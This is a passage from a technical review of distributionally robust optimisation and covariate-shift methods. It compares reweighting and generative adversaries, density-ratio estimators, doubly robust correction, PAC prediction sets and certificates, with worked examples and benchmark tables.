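- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data.

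The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 | 19.6 | 68.3 | 40.3 |
| Chi-square DRO | 4.7 | 15.7 | 68.5 | 41.8 |
| CVaR | 24.4 | 11.2 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| KL-DRO | 28.1 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 30.3 | not run | not run |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 53.5 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
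| Group DRO with known groups | 67.7 | 55.2 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

Among the methods that are not given the groups, RP-DRO scores highest on every dataset. On FDCL18 it nearly matches group DRO. On Waterbirds its lead over KL-DRO is smaller than RP-DRO's standard deviation of 3 points, and on CelebA it is 33 points behind group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 87% on BiasedSST, by 5 points on FDCL18 and by 3 points on CelebA.

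These figures depend heavily on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the researchers kept, because worst-group accuracy can change a lot between checkpoints. Without group labels, the parametric methods selected a checkpoint using a rule called Minmax. It computes each saved classifier's weighted error on validation data under the ratios of every saved adversary, then keeps the classifier whose highest error is lowest. It excludes adversaries whose KL divergence exceeds log 10, a limit that still allows all the weight to fall on a tenth of the data.

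Michel and colleagues tested the Minmax rule on P-DRO in 2021. With one setting on BiasedSST, choosing the checkpoint by average accuracy gave 0% accuracy on the worst validation group. A version of Minmax that needs less memory gave 32%, and choosing by worst-group accuracy with known groups gave 51%. ERM also benefits when group labels are used to choose the checkpoint and settings. On FDCL18, this raised its worst-group test accuracy from 20% to 34% with the same training objective.

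### Mislabelled examples and small batches

To find out why the parametric adversary did better, Michel and colleagues replaced a growing share of the BiasedSST training labels with random ones. With 10% of the labels replaced, the average accuracy of chi-square, CVaR and KL-DRO fell from about 85% to about 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5 points. With 50% replaced, every method performed at chance.

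Random labelling errors usually cause high losses but share no common feature, so they are harder for a network to pick out than a group of reviews that all begin with the same word. The adversary's weights support this explanation. Positive reviews starting with "so," make up 2.5% of the data. Among validation examples early in training, they made up 26% of the tenth that the adversary weighted most, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. Many of the other high-loss examples were ambiguous, such as a review labelled negative that describes "an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss".

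The batch-size test examined how much accuracy is lost by normalising within batches. The examples on which the shortcut fails make up 5% of the data, so a batch of 8 contains none of them 66% of the time, compared with 4% for a batch of 64. When they are missing, the normalisation gives all the weight to ordinary examples. The table gives BiasedSST accuracies over three runs with τ = 0.1.

| Training | Worst group | Average |
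|---|---|---|
| ERM, batches of 64 | 33.0 | 92.4 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 4 | 37.5 | 92.3 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 8 | 38.1 | 91.6 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 16 | 41.7 | 91.2 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 32 | 42.3 | 89.8 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 64 | 44.2 | 88.3 |
| RP-DRO, batches of 128 | 42.3 | 88.2 |

Batches of 4 and 8 did worst. The differences among batch sizes of 16 and above are within the spread between runs. As batches shrink, both accuracies move towards those of ERM, the limiting case described earlier.

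ERM scores 33.0% on the worst group here but 2.2% in the main table, and the paper does not explain the difference. The most likely cause is how the checkpoint was chosen. The main table uses selection rules that need no group labels, whereas the label-noise test kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. If the batch-size test did the same, ERM would gain for the same reason it gained on FDCL18. RP-DRO then beats ERM by about 11 points when both use group labels to choose a checkpoint, compared with 49 points when neither does. The comparison is rough because the batch-size test did not tune τ, but it suggests that much of the larger gap comes from how the checkpoint was chosen.

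### Why a weaker search can give a better model

Michel and colleagues also let the adversary take several steps for each step of the classifier, which brings it closer to the exact worst ratio. They tested this with a linear classifier on a small problem with two groups, one of them rare. Accuracy on the worse group fell as the adversary took more steps, and it fell further when the adversary was a larger network.

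They suggest that simultaneous updates stop a flexible adversary from reaching the exact solution, which puts its weight on noisy and very difficult examples. But their training curves also show instability, which is a simpler problem. With a linear adversary, training settled at equal accuracy for both groups when the updates were simultaneous, but never settled when the adversary took 100 steps for each classifier step. A linear adversary has little capacity to single out noisy examples, so instability must be at least part of the explanation.

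This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns a different set of distributions from the test accuracy. The exact worst case covers every ratio in W, while the benchmarks measure only the worst of a few groups. An adversary that misses most of W can still direct training towards the right groups. A third model, C, with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.7, illustrates this.

| Model | Risk under P | Highest risk found by reweighting {1, 4} against {2, 3} | True worst-case risk, B = 2 |
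|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.413 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

ERM selects model A, exact DRO selects B and the limited adversary selects C. If the test data are a mixture of the two groups, C is the best choice, because its risk is never above 0.425. If the test data consist of cases 3 and 4, C's risk is 0.575, well above the adversary's estimate of 0.425, and B is better.

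A restricted adversary therefore helps when its restrictions match the shifts that occur. An analyst who chooses the restriction deliberately, for example by naming groups, can say which shifts it covers. If the restriction comes from stopping early, the shifts it covers depend on learning rates and step counts, and the only evidence that they are the right ones is accuracy on labelled groups.

### Generators that produce new cases

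P-DRO and RP-DRO only reweight training examples, so they cannot represent a new kind of case. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, instead train the predictor on data that the adversary generates. Their adversary is a diffusion model, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. It learns by predicting the noise added to real cases during training, and the average error of these predictions is the reconstruction loss. The uncertainty set contains every diffusion model whose reconstruction loss on the training data is at most a budget ε. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, extend the method to other generative models and call the extended version GAS-DRO.

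The budget limits the KL divergence of P from Q, up to terms that do not depend on the generator's parameters. The KL ball described earlier limits the divergence of Q from P instead, which rules out cases that have no probability under P. When a tenth of the probability moves from the four equally likely cases to a new fifth case, the divergence of P from Q is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The set can therefore include such shifts and is no longer a set of density ratios.

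Let F(φ) be the predictor's risk on data from generator φ, and J(φ) the generator's reconstruction loss. The inner search runs for K rounds. Each round updates the generator's parameters to increase F − μJ, where μ is the weight on reconstruction loss, then raises μ if J exceeds the budget ε and lowers it otherwise. The gradient of F comes from policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning technique that treats the predictor's loss on each generated case as a reward.

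The convergence theorem for this search has a short proof. Suppose the generator φ_k in round k maximises F(φ) + μ_k(ε − J(φ)) exactly, and let φ* be the worst generator within the budget. Since J(φ*) is at most ε,

F(φ*) ≤ F(φ*) + μ_k(ε − J(φ*)) ≤ F(φ_k) + μ_k(ε − J(φ_k))

The gap F(φ*) − F(φ_k) is therefore at most μ_k(ε − J(φ_k)). A standard argument about the updates of μ shows that the average of this bound over the rounds is at most of order 1/√K, so the average gap vanishes as K grows.

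The second inequality needs an exact maximiser in every round. Wen and Yang use this property in their proof but do not list it among the theorem's assumptions. For a neural generator, the objective has many local maxima, and gradient ascent can stop at any of them. If φ_k misses the maximum by δ_k, the bound grows by the average of the δ_k, and running more rounds does not necessarily reduce that average. The theorem shows that μ settles, but it assumes that the worst generator can be found for each value of μ, which is the difficult part. Individual generators can also exceed the budget during the search, so the search can return a risk that is too high as well as one that is too low.

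A second theorem shows that, with enough rounds and generated data, the predictor gets close to a point where small changes barely reduce the worst-case risk, apart from an error proportional to how far the inner search falls short of the worst case. This point can be a local minimum, and Wen and Yang acknowledged in 2025 that a global guarantee usually can't be obtained.

Their 2026 corollary separates the two causes of shortfall. Suppose every possible test distribution lies within Wasserstein distance Γ (gamma) of some generator within the budget, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The average shortfall is then at most LΓ plus a search term of order 1/√K. With L = 0.5 and Γ = 0.1, the generator family can add up to 0.05 to the average shortfall, however long the search runs. Estimating Γ would require knowing the possible test distributions, information the analyst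 lacks.

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour). They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, then tested on 14 sets from earlier years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom.

| Method | Mean squared error, average of 14 sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
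| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein DRO in a generator's latent space | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. Training on generated data without an adversary achieved more than 60% of GAS-DRO's average improvement over ordinary training, but a much smaller share of its improvement on the worst test set. P-DRO's lead over KL-DRO was smaller here than on the text datasets.

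Some generators supply samples but not probabilities or reconstruction losses. GDRO, the method in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026), needs only samples from the original generator. A second generator acts as the adversary, and its samples must stay within a given Sinkhorn divergence of the original ones. This divergence is a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance that is quick to estimate from two sets of samples. Zhang, Li and Jin's inner theorem has the same 1/√K rate, but they explicitly assume an exact maximiser and note that an approximate one adds its average error to the bound.

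Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the final decision is from the best robust one when the loss is convex in the decision. They acknowledge that one term of this bound, 2c, does not shrink with more computation. Here c is their limit on how much any allowed adversary can change the expected loss. For every decision, the worst-case risk and the expected loss under the original generator differ by at most c, so a decision-maker who ignored the adversary and minimised that expected loss would also come within 2c of the best worst-case risk. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the robust procedure improves on the ordinary one, and the argument for using it depends on experiments.

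There were three experiments. In the first two, a shop orders stock before knowing demand. One uses simulated data that include rare surges, and the other uses M5, a dataset of real retail sales. In the third, a robot crosses a space among pedestrians whose future paths come from SocialGAN, an existing generator that provides only samples.

| Method | Simulated shop, regret in rare conditions | M5, average cost | Robot, collisions in 200 tasks | Robot, arrivals in 200 tasks |
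|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, no robustness | 22.6 | 1,230 | 22 | 200 |
| KL reweighting of its samples | 26.6 | 1,459 | 14 | 200 |
| Wasserstein shifts of its samples | 18.4 | 1,213 | 34 | 142 |
| GAS-DRO | 15.9 | 1,712 | not run | not run |
| GDRO | 9.0 | 1,203 | 11 | 195 |

GDRO had the lowest regret, the lowest cost and the fewest collisions. However, it saved only 2% on M5 compared with no robustness, and it had only three fewer collisions than KL reweighting. The Wasserstein adversary moved pedestrians onto paths that SocialGAN would not generate, and the robot often took distorted routes and missed its goal. GAS-DRO, the best method in Wen and Yang's forecasting test, was the most expensive on M5. It ordered about a third more stock than the method without robustness and rarely ran out, but the surplus cost more than the shortages it prevented.

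## What do errors in estimated density ratios cost?

The adversaries in the previous section search for a bad test distribution because the analyst doesn't know which one will occur. Sometimes the analyst already has unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q, such as scans from a new hospital that no doctor has read yet. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from P and Q are enough to estimate the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The analyst then weights each labelled training case by the estimate ŵ(x).

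### Learning the ratio from two samples

Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other magnifies the errors of both estimates. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of inputs from P and Q. Its output g(x) is the probability that x came from P. An ideal classifier returns p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so

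w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1

For example, an input that came from P with probability 1/3 has a ratio of 2. If the samples differ in size, the analyst multiplies this ratio by the size of the P sample divided by the size of the Q sample.

Least-squares fitting minimises the mean squared distance between ŵ and w under P. Half of this distance is

½ E_P[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_P[ŵ²] − E_P[w ŵ] + constant = ½ E_P[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ] + constant

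The second step uses the change-of-measure identity. It removes the unknown w, and the analyst can estimate the two remaining averages from the samples.

KL fitting minimises the KL divergence of Q from the distribution that ŵ implies. This amounts to maximising the average of log ŵ over the test inputs while keeping the average of ŵ over the training inputs at 1. Without that constraint, scaling up every weight would always increase the average of log ŵ.

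In the four-case example, if each case has its own value of ŵ, all three methods estimate that value as the case's share of the test sample divided by its share of the training sample. Their estimates differ when inputs are continuous and the model has to generalise between similar inputs.

Kimura and Hino describe a fourth method, moment matching, which weights the training inputs so that their mean or other moments match those of the test inputs. They caution that matching a finite number of moments may not recover the true ratio. They also report that estimates become much less accurate when P and Q are far apart. Telescoping estimators address this by creating intermediate datasets and multiplying the ratios between neighbouring ones.

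### Bias and variance

Suppose the four cases have four different inputs, the true ratio is (0, 0, 2, 2) and the estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5). Model A's risk under Q is 0.65, but the estimated ratio gives 0.525. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, split the error of a weighted sample average into two parts:

E_Q[ℓ] − (1/n) Σ ŵᵢ ℓᵢ = E_P[(w − ŵ) ℓ] + ( E_P[ŵ ℓ] − (1/n) Σ ŵᵢ ℓᵢ )

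The first part is the bias that the estimated ratio causes. Here the bias is 0.125, within the total-variation bound of 0.25, and collecting more labelled cases does not reduce it. The second part is sampling error, which averages to zero if ŵ is estimated from separate data.

The sampling error depends on how uneven the weights are. A weighted average of n independent numbers with equal variance σ² has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)². For weights that average 1, this is about the variance of an unweighted average of n/E_P[w²] numbers, and n/E_P[w²] is called the effective sample size. The true ratio has a second moment of 2, so 1,000 labelled cases have an effective sample size of about 500. The estimated ratio has a second moment of 1.25, which raises the effective sample size to about 800.

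The estimated ratio therefore has more bias but less variance. For model A, the mean squared error of the weighted average is 0.67/n with the true ratio and 0.016 + 0.34/n with the estimate. The estimate is slightly better for samples of up to 20 cases. With 1,000 cases, its typical error is 0.126, compared with 0.026 for the true ratio.

An inaccurate ratio can still lead to the right choice of model. The estimate gives model B a risk of 0.475, so B ranks ahead of A, as it does under the true ratio. A flatter estimate, such as (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2), would reverse the order, giving A a risk of 0.45 and B a risk of 0.46.

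### Why large ratios are hard

The second moment can grow quickly with the size of the shift. If P is a normal distribution with variance 1 and Q is the same distribution with its mean moved by μ, then E_P[w²] = exp(μ²). A shift of half a standard deviation reduces the effective sample size to 78% of the actual number of cases. A shift of two standard deviations reduces it to 1.8%, so 10,000 cases give an effective sample size of about 183.

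Ratios can also be very large when P and Q are close in total variation. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) constructs an example. In a one-dimensional version, P is uniform between 0 and 1. A sample from Q comes from P with probability 0.9, and otherwise from the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.001. The total variation distance is just under 0.1, but the ratio of Q's density to P's on the small interval is about 101.

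About a tenth of the test inputs fall in that interval, but a training sample of 1,000 inputs can easily contain none from it. The least-squares objective then has no squared term to limit ŵ there, so a flexible model can keep lowering the objective by raising ŵ in the interval without limit. If one training case does fall in the interval, it carries about a tenth of the total weight.

Learned ratios can also be too small in the tail. In Enabe and Provasi's tests with normal distributions, a neural network underestimated the ratio's second moment by between 26% and 87% at the larger shifts. At a shift of two standard deviations, its weights gave an effective sample size of 4.3% of the cases instead of the correct 1.8%. On real data, kernel versions of KL and least-squares fitting with default settings gave an effective sample size of about 97%, because their weights were almost constant.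 A high effective sample size can therefore mean that the estimator has missed the shift.

Checking averages doesn't reliably reveal such errors. At a shift of half a standard deviation, a network trained by least squares reproduced the total weight and the first two moments of Q to within sampling noise. Its root-mean-square distance from the true ratio was still 0.127, more than twice the limit of 0.05 that Enabe and Provasi had set in advance. Explicitly training the network to match the total weight and moments reduced the distance to 0.080.

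The simplest remedy for large weights is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit B with B. If the true ratio is (0, 0, 1, 3), clipping at 2 gives (0, 0, 1, 2) and halves the second moment from 2.5 to 1.25. It also removes a quarter of the probability and lowers model A's estimated risk from 0.825 to 0.575. Dividing the clipped weights by their mean of 0.75 raises the estimate to 0.77, which is still too low because the fourth case's weight is 2.67 instead of 3. Tempering, which raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1, also makes the estimate more stable but adds bias.

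### Estimating a bounded ratio first

A relative density ratio compares Q with a mixture of P and Q instead of with P alone. If the mixture contains a share α of Q, the relative ratio is

φ(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α)

The relative density ratio φ never exceeds 1/α, however large the ordinary ratio w is. Some methods use φ as the weight, which introduces bias. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, instead recover w by estimating φ with a kernel method, truncating the estimate, and transforming it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

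The truncation matters because the last step magnifies errors when φ is close to its limit. With α = 1/2, a ratio of 100 corresponds to φ = 1.980. If the estimate of φ is 0.01 too low, the recovered ratio is only about 66. Liu and colleagues cap the recovered ratio at a threshold D that grows with the sample size.

Their error rates depend on two properties of the shift: the smoothness of φ, measured by a number ι (iota) of at least 1/2, and the highest order m for which E_P[w^m] is finite. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of φ falls as n to the power −ι/(2ι + 1), which is the best possible rate. The error of the recovered ratio falls more slowly, with that exponent multiplied by 1 − 4/m.

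If ι = 1 and every moment is finite, as for the unbounded ratio w(x) = −log x with x between 0 and 1, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. If the bound uses only moments up to m = 8, halving the error takes 64 times as much. The theorem holds for any m above 2, but the bound shrinks as the data grow only if m is above 4.

Liu and colleagues then use the recovered ratio to weight a kernel regression. When every moment is finite, the regression error falls at nearly the same rate as if the ratio were known, provided the number of unlabelled inputs is at least of order n_L to the power 1 + 1/(2ι), where n_L is the number of labelled cases. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled cases would require about 32,000 unlabelled inputs if ι = 1 and a million if ι = 1/2. Collecting that many is feasible for web text but rarely for patient data.

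### Correcting the ratio with a regression model

Even a consistent estimate of the density ratio usually converges more slowly than 1/√n, and importance weighting carries the estimation error into the estimated risk. Kato and colleagues reduce the error in the estimated risk with a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a regression model.

The idea is easiest to see for the risk of one fixed model. Let h(x) be its expected loss at input x and ĥ(x) a prediction of that loss. The doubly robust estimate is

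E_Q[ĥ] + E_P[ŵ (ℓ − ĥ)]

The first term applies the predicted losses to the test inputs. The second corrects them using the real labels in the training data. Since E_Q[ĥ] = E_P[w ĥ], subtracting the estimate from the true risk leaves

E_P[(w − ŵ)(h − ĥ)]

This error is zero if either the ratio or the regression is exact. Otherwise its size is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors.

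Suppose the regression predicts model A's losses as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so only the last is wrong. The predictions alone give a risk of 0.55, and the estimated weights alone give 0.525. The doubly robust estimate is 0.55 + 0.075 = 0.625, only 0.025 below the true value.

To train a model f with squared loss, Kato and colleagues first fit a pilot regression f₀ to the labels. With n training cases and n′ test inputs x′ⱼ, they then minimise

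(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) [ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² − (f₀(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² ] + (1/n′) Σ (f₀(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ))²

The last term compares f with the pilot's predictions on the test inputs, and the first term corrects for the pilot's mistakes. Kato and colleagues fit ŵ and f₀ on one half of the data and evaluate this objective on the other half, so that neither is fitted to the cases used for the correction. They then swap the halves and minimise the sum of the two objectives.

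*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) proves a finite-sample bound for this estimator. With high probability, the excess risk under Q is at most four times the product of the two root-mean-square errors, plus terms of order 1/√n + 1/√n′ for suitable neural networks. If 10,000 cases reduce each error to 0.1, matching the slow rate n^(−1/4), the product is 0.01. This equals 1/√n, so errors in the ratio no longer dominate.

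The bound assumes that the outcomes and the estimated ratio are bounded, and that the model class contains the true regression function. The last assumption removes much of the need for weighting because, as Kato and colleagues point out, ordinary training on P also finds the best model for Q when the class is correctly specified. Their own large-sample results also cover misspecified classes, where weighting matters more.

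Lee and Ma also state a faster bound of order 1/n for models with a fixed number of parameters, regardless of how accurate ŵ and f₀ are, but this bound cannot hold without some further condition. If ŵ is zero everywhere, the correction disappears and the procedure fits f to the pilot's predictions, however wrong they are. The product bound does not have this problem.

### Putting a set around the estimate

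Doubly robust correction gives a more accurate estimate, but not an upper bound on the risk. An analyst who wants a bound can put an interval around each estimated ratio and take the worst case over all ratios inside the intervals.

Intervals of plus or minus 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) allow the first two ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and the last two between 1 and 2, so they contain the true ratio (0, 0, 2, 2). To find the worst ratio for model A, we set every ratio to its lower limit, which gives a total of 2. We then raise the ratios in order of loss, starting with the highest loss, until they reach the required total of 4. The ratios for cases 4 and 3 both rise to 2, so the worst-case risk is 0.65.

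The table shows the effect of the interval width. Negative ratios are not allowed, and the ratios must average 1.

| Half-width of the intervals | Worst ratio for model A | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25, 1.75, 1.75) | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.650 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1.5, 2.5) | 0.738 |
| 3.5 | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 1.000 |

With a half-width of 0, the method is importance weighting with the estimated ratio. With a half-width of 3.5, the set includes every distribution on the four cases, so the worst case is the largest of their losses. Half-widths in between give DRO over a set chosen partly from the test inputs. At 0.25, the set excludes the true ratio, and the computed worst case is below the true risk.

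Unlike a plain cap, the intervals use information about the direction of the shift. They give the same bound as the cap B = 2 for model A, but a tighter one for a model with the same losses in reverse order (1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1). That model's true risk is 0.15. The intervals give a bound of 0.40, while the cap gives 0.65 because it allows the first two cases to become twice as common. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* similarly argues for combining an estimated ratio with an assumption such as covariate shift, to avoid DRO's overly cautious solutions.

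### Prediction sets that allow for errors in the ratio

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, used interval weights to build a complete algorithm for classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one. A set is correct if it contains the true label. The sets are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build them, their error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.

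The classifier gives every label a score, and the set contains the labels whose score is at least a threshold τ (tau). Raising τ makes the sets smaller but causes more errors, so the aim is to find the highest threshold that is still safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and sort the inputs into ten bins according to the density ratio it implies.
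2. Count how many held-out source and target inputs fall in each bin. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, for each distribution's probability of that bin, and widen it slightly to allow for variation within the bin. Dividing the ends of the target interval by the opposite ends of the source interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the ratio.
3. For a candidate threshold τ, give each labelled source case its upper limit if the prediction set misses the true label, and its lower limit if the set contains it.
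4. Keep each case with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest upper limit b. With the true weights, this rejection sampling would turn the source sample into a sample from the target.
5. Compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among the cases kept. Raise τ until the bound exceeds ε, and use the last threshold that passed.

Step 3 finds the worst weights in one pass, because the upper bound can only rise when a missed case gains weight or a correct case loses it. But the algorithm can overstate the error rate because it ignores the requirement that ratios average 1. Suppose the prediction sets miss only case 4 in the running example. With the intervals above, step 3 gives weights of (0, 0, 1, 2) and an error rate of 2/3, before any allowance for sampling. Requiring the weights to average 1 would give (0, 0, 2, 2) and an error rate of 1/2, which is the true rate.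 Park and colleagues left the constraint out because it makes the maximisation hard to solve exactly.

Rejection sampling also discards data. With true weights, it keeps 1/b of the cases on average, so a single bin with a very high upper limit can leave few cases for the final bound.

Park and colleagues tested the method, called PS-W, on DomainNet, which has 345 image classes in six styles, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On DomainNet, the source contained all six styles and the target contained one. On ImageNet, the target images had synthetic corruptions or adversarial changes. The permitted error rate was 10%, with δ = 0.00001. Each cell of the table gives the average error rate over 100 trials and then the average number of labels in a set.

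| Target | No correction | Classifier's weights treated as exact | Binned weights without intervals | PS-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.4%, 10.8 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 10.5%, 26.1 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 10.7%, 177.4 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 9.5%, 15.9 | 6.1%, 35.8 |
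| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 7.4%, 7.8 | 4.9%, 13.9 |

PS-W's error rate stayed below 10% on all nine targets in the study. Binning the weights removed most of the excess error, but the error rate was still slightly too high on three targets. A more cautious baseline divides the permitted error by the largest weight and ignores the others. Its error rate also stayed below 10%, but it returned every label on four targets.

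The protection makes the sets larger. Without any shift, PS-W returned 17 labels on average, when about 10 would have been enough. On infographics, where the underlying classifier was wrong 71% of the time, the sets met the guarantee but contained well over half of the 345 labels, so they gave the user very little information.

The guarantee also requires the densities of P and Q to be nearly constant within each bin. In general, this takes a number of bins that grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Using ten bins based on a classifier's output is a heuristic, and Park and colleagues say that there is no systematic way to choose the number of bins or the allowance for variation within them. The low error rates are evidence that the heuristic worked on these datasets, but they do not verify that the densities were nearly constant within each bin.

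### Clipping with a measured correction

Wang and Goel's clipping method doesn't require an interval for each case. It builds on conformal prediction, which uses the scores of held-out labelled cases to set the threshold for prediction sets. In the weighted version, each score's weight is its estimated density ratio, so a few very large ratios can determine the threshold.

Wang and Goel apply the clip while fitting the ratio, instead of clipping a finished estimate. They minimise the least-squares objective over functions that never exceed B. The probability that clipping removes is

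Δ_B = E_P[(w − B)+] = 1 − E_P[min(w, B)]

The analyst can estimate the second form by averaging the fitted weights over training inputs and subtracting the result from 1. Clipping can reduce the prediction sets' coverage by at most this amount, so Wang and Goel raise the target coverage by the estimate plus a small margin for sampling error.

They illustrate the trade-off with the ratio w(x) = 1/(2√x) for inputs uniform between 0 and 1. Its second moment is infinite, but clipping at B removes only 1/(4B) of the probability. With B = 5, an analyst who wants 80% coverage aims for 85%, plus the margin. With B = 1, clipping removes a quarter of the probability, so the target would be 105% and the sets would have to contain every label. Unweighted conformal prediction would need the same 25-point correction.

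If the class of ratios contains the true one, the actual coverage is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 2Δ_B plus 12 times an error parameter. The sample sizes in the theorem depend on B but not on the higher moments of w. The number of unlabelled source inputs still grows as B⁴ divided by the fourth power of the error parameter, which is about 100 million, before constants, for B = 5 and an error parameter of 0.05. The clipped fitting problem can also be hard to solve, because clipping makes it non-convex even for linear models.

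The experiment used far less data, drawn from iWildCam, a collection of about 203,000 photographs of 182 animal species from cameras around the world. In each of 30 trials, Wang and Goel drew 20 training locations and 20 new test locations, and aimed for 80% coverage. Unweighted conformal prediction covered too few labels on average. Ordinary weighting came close to 80% on average, but its coverage varied more between trials than the clipped method's. When ratios were clipped only at 40 or 80, coverage fell significantly below the target, so correcting for the clipping bias does not compensate for a badly estimated ratio.

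### Certificates that leave out the ratio error

Enabe and Provasi use learned ratios to certify a model's risk. Their certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound, which covers the average risk of a model drawn at random from a distribution ρ (rho) that the analyst may choose after seeing the data. The price of this freedom is the KL divergence of ρ from a prior distribution π, fixed beforehand. In its simplest form, for weighted losses between 0 and 1, the bound adds the following margin to the average weighted loss on n cases:

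√( (KL(ρ, π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

With 10,000 cases, a KL divergence of 10 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.035. If the weights can reach 5, the analyst must divide the weighted losses by 5 and then multiply the bound by 5, which raises the margin to 0.17. Enabe and Provasi clip the weights at 5 and use a sharper version of the bound.

This margin covers only sampling error. A certificate for the risk under Q must also include the bias E_P[(w − ŵ)ℓ], which the analyst cannot compute without knowing w. In experiments on real data, Enabe and Provasi certified only the weighted risk and compared the result with the error on labelled test cases.

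The experiments used a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing records, with several months between the training and test periods, and data from five pairs of American states, where the task was to predict income. Weighted training helped modestly. It reduced the test error by 1.4% to 5.9% of its value on four pairs of states, but increased it when a model trained on Florida data was used in Alaska.

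The certificates were less reliable. In ten runs on each dataset or pair, the certificate was at least as high as the test error in a median of 70% of runs, below the 90% threshold that Enabe and Provasi had set.

| Change in the share of positive labels | Runs in which the certificate held |
|---|---|
| Almost none (three pairs of states) | 100% |
| 0.06 (Florida to Alaska) | 40% |
| 0.14 (California to South Dakota) | 30% |
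| 0.42 (bank, earlier to later months) | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi conclude that the failures come from violations of covariate shift. At the bank, the share of customers who subscribed rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. If customers with the same characteristics became more willing to subscribe, a ratio based only on inputs can't correct for that. But a change in inputs can also change the share of positive labels without violating covariate shift. In that case, an inaccurate ratio, or clipping at 5, would also make the certificate too low. Labelled cases from the target could help distinguish these explanations.

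## How is the worst case estimated when only some variables may shift?

Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, independent of the input, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Any model is then wrong half the time on every input. A cap of 2 on the joint density ratio, which covers inputs and labels together, allows a test distribution made up entirely of wrong predictions, so the worst-case risk is 1.0. But shifting only the inputs leaves the risk at 0.5. Under covariate shift, where only the inputs shift, the joint set therefore gives a bound twice the true worst case.

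The remedy is to let the ratio depend only on the input. Averaging over the labels at each input then gives

E_P[w(X) ℓ] = E_P[w(X) μ(X)], where μ(x) = E_P[ℓ | X = x]

The function μ is the conditional risk, the mean loss at a given input. The objectives for capped and divergence sets still apply, with μ in place of the loss. Under a cap B, for instance, the worst-case risk is the CVaR of the conditional risk:

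min over η of { η + B · E[(μ(X) − η)+] }

In the running example, suppose cases 1 and 4 share one input but have different labels, and cases 2 and 3 share another input but have different labels. Model A's conditional risks are then 0.55 and 0.25. With B = 2, its worst-case risk is 0.55 over the input-only set and 0.65 over the joint set. Averaging over labels never raises the worst-case risk, and it changes nothing if the input determines the label.

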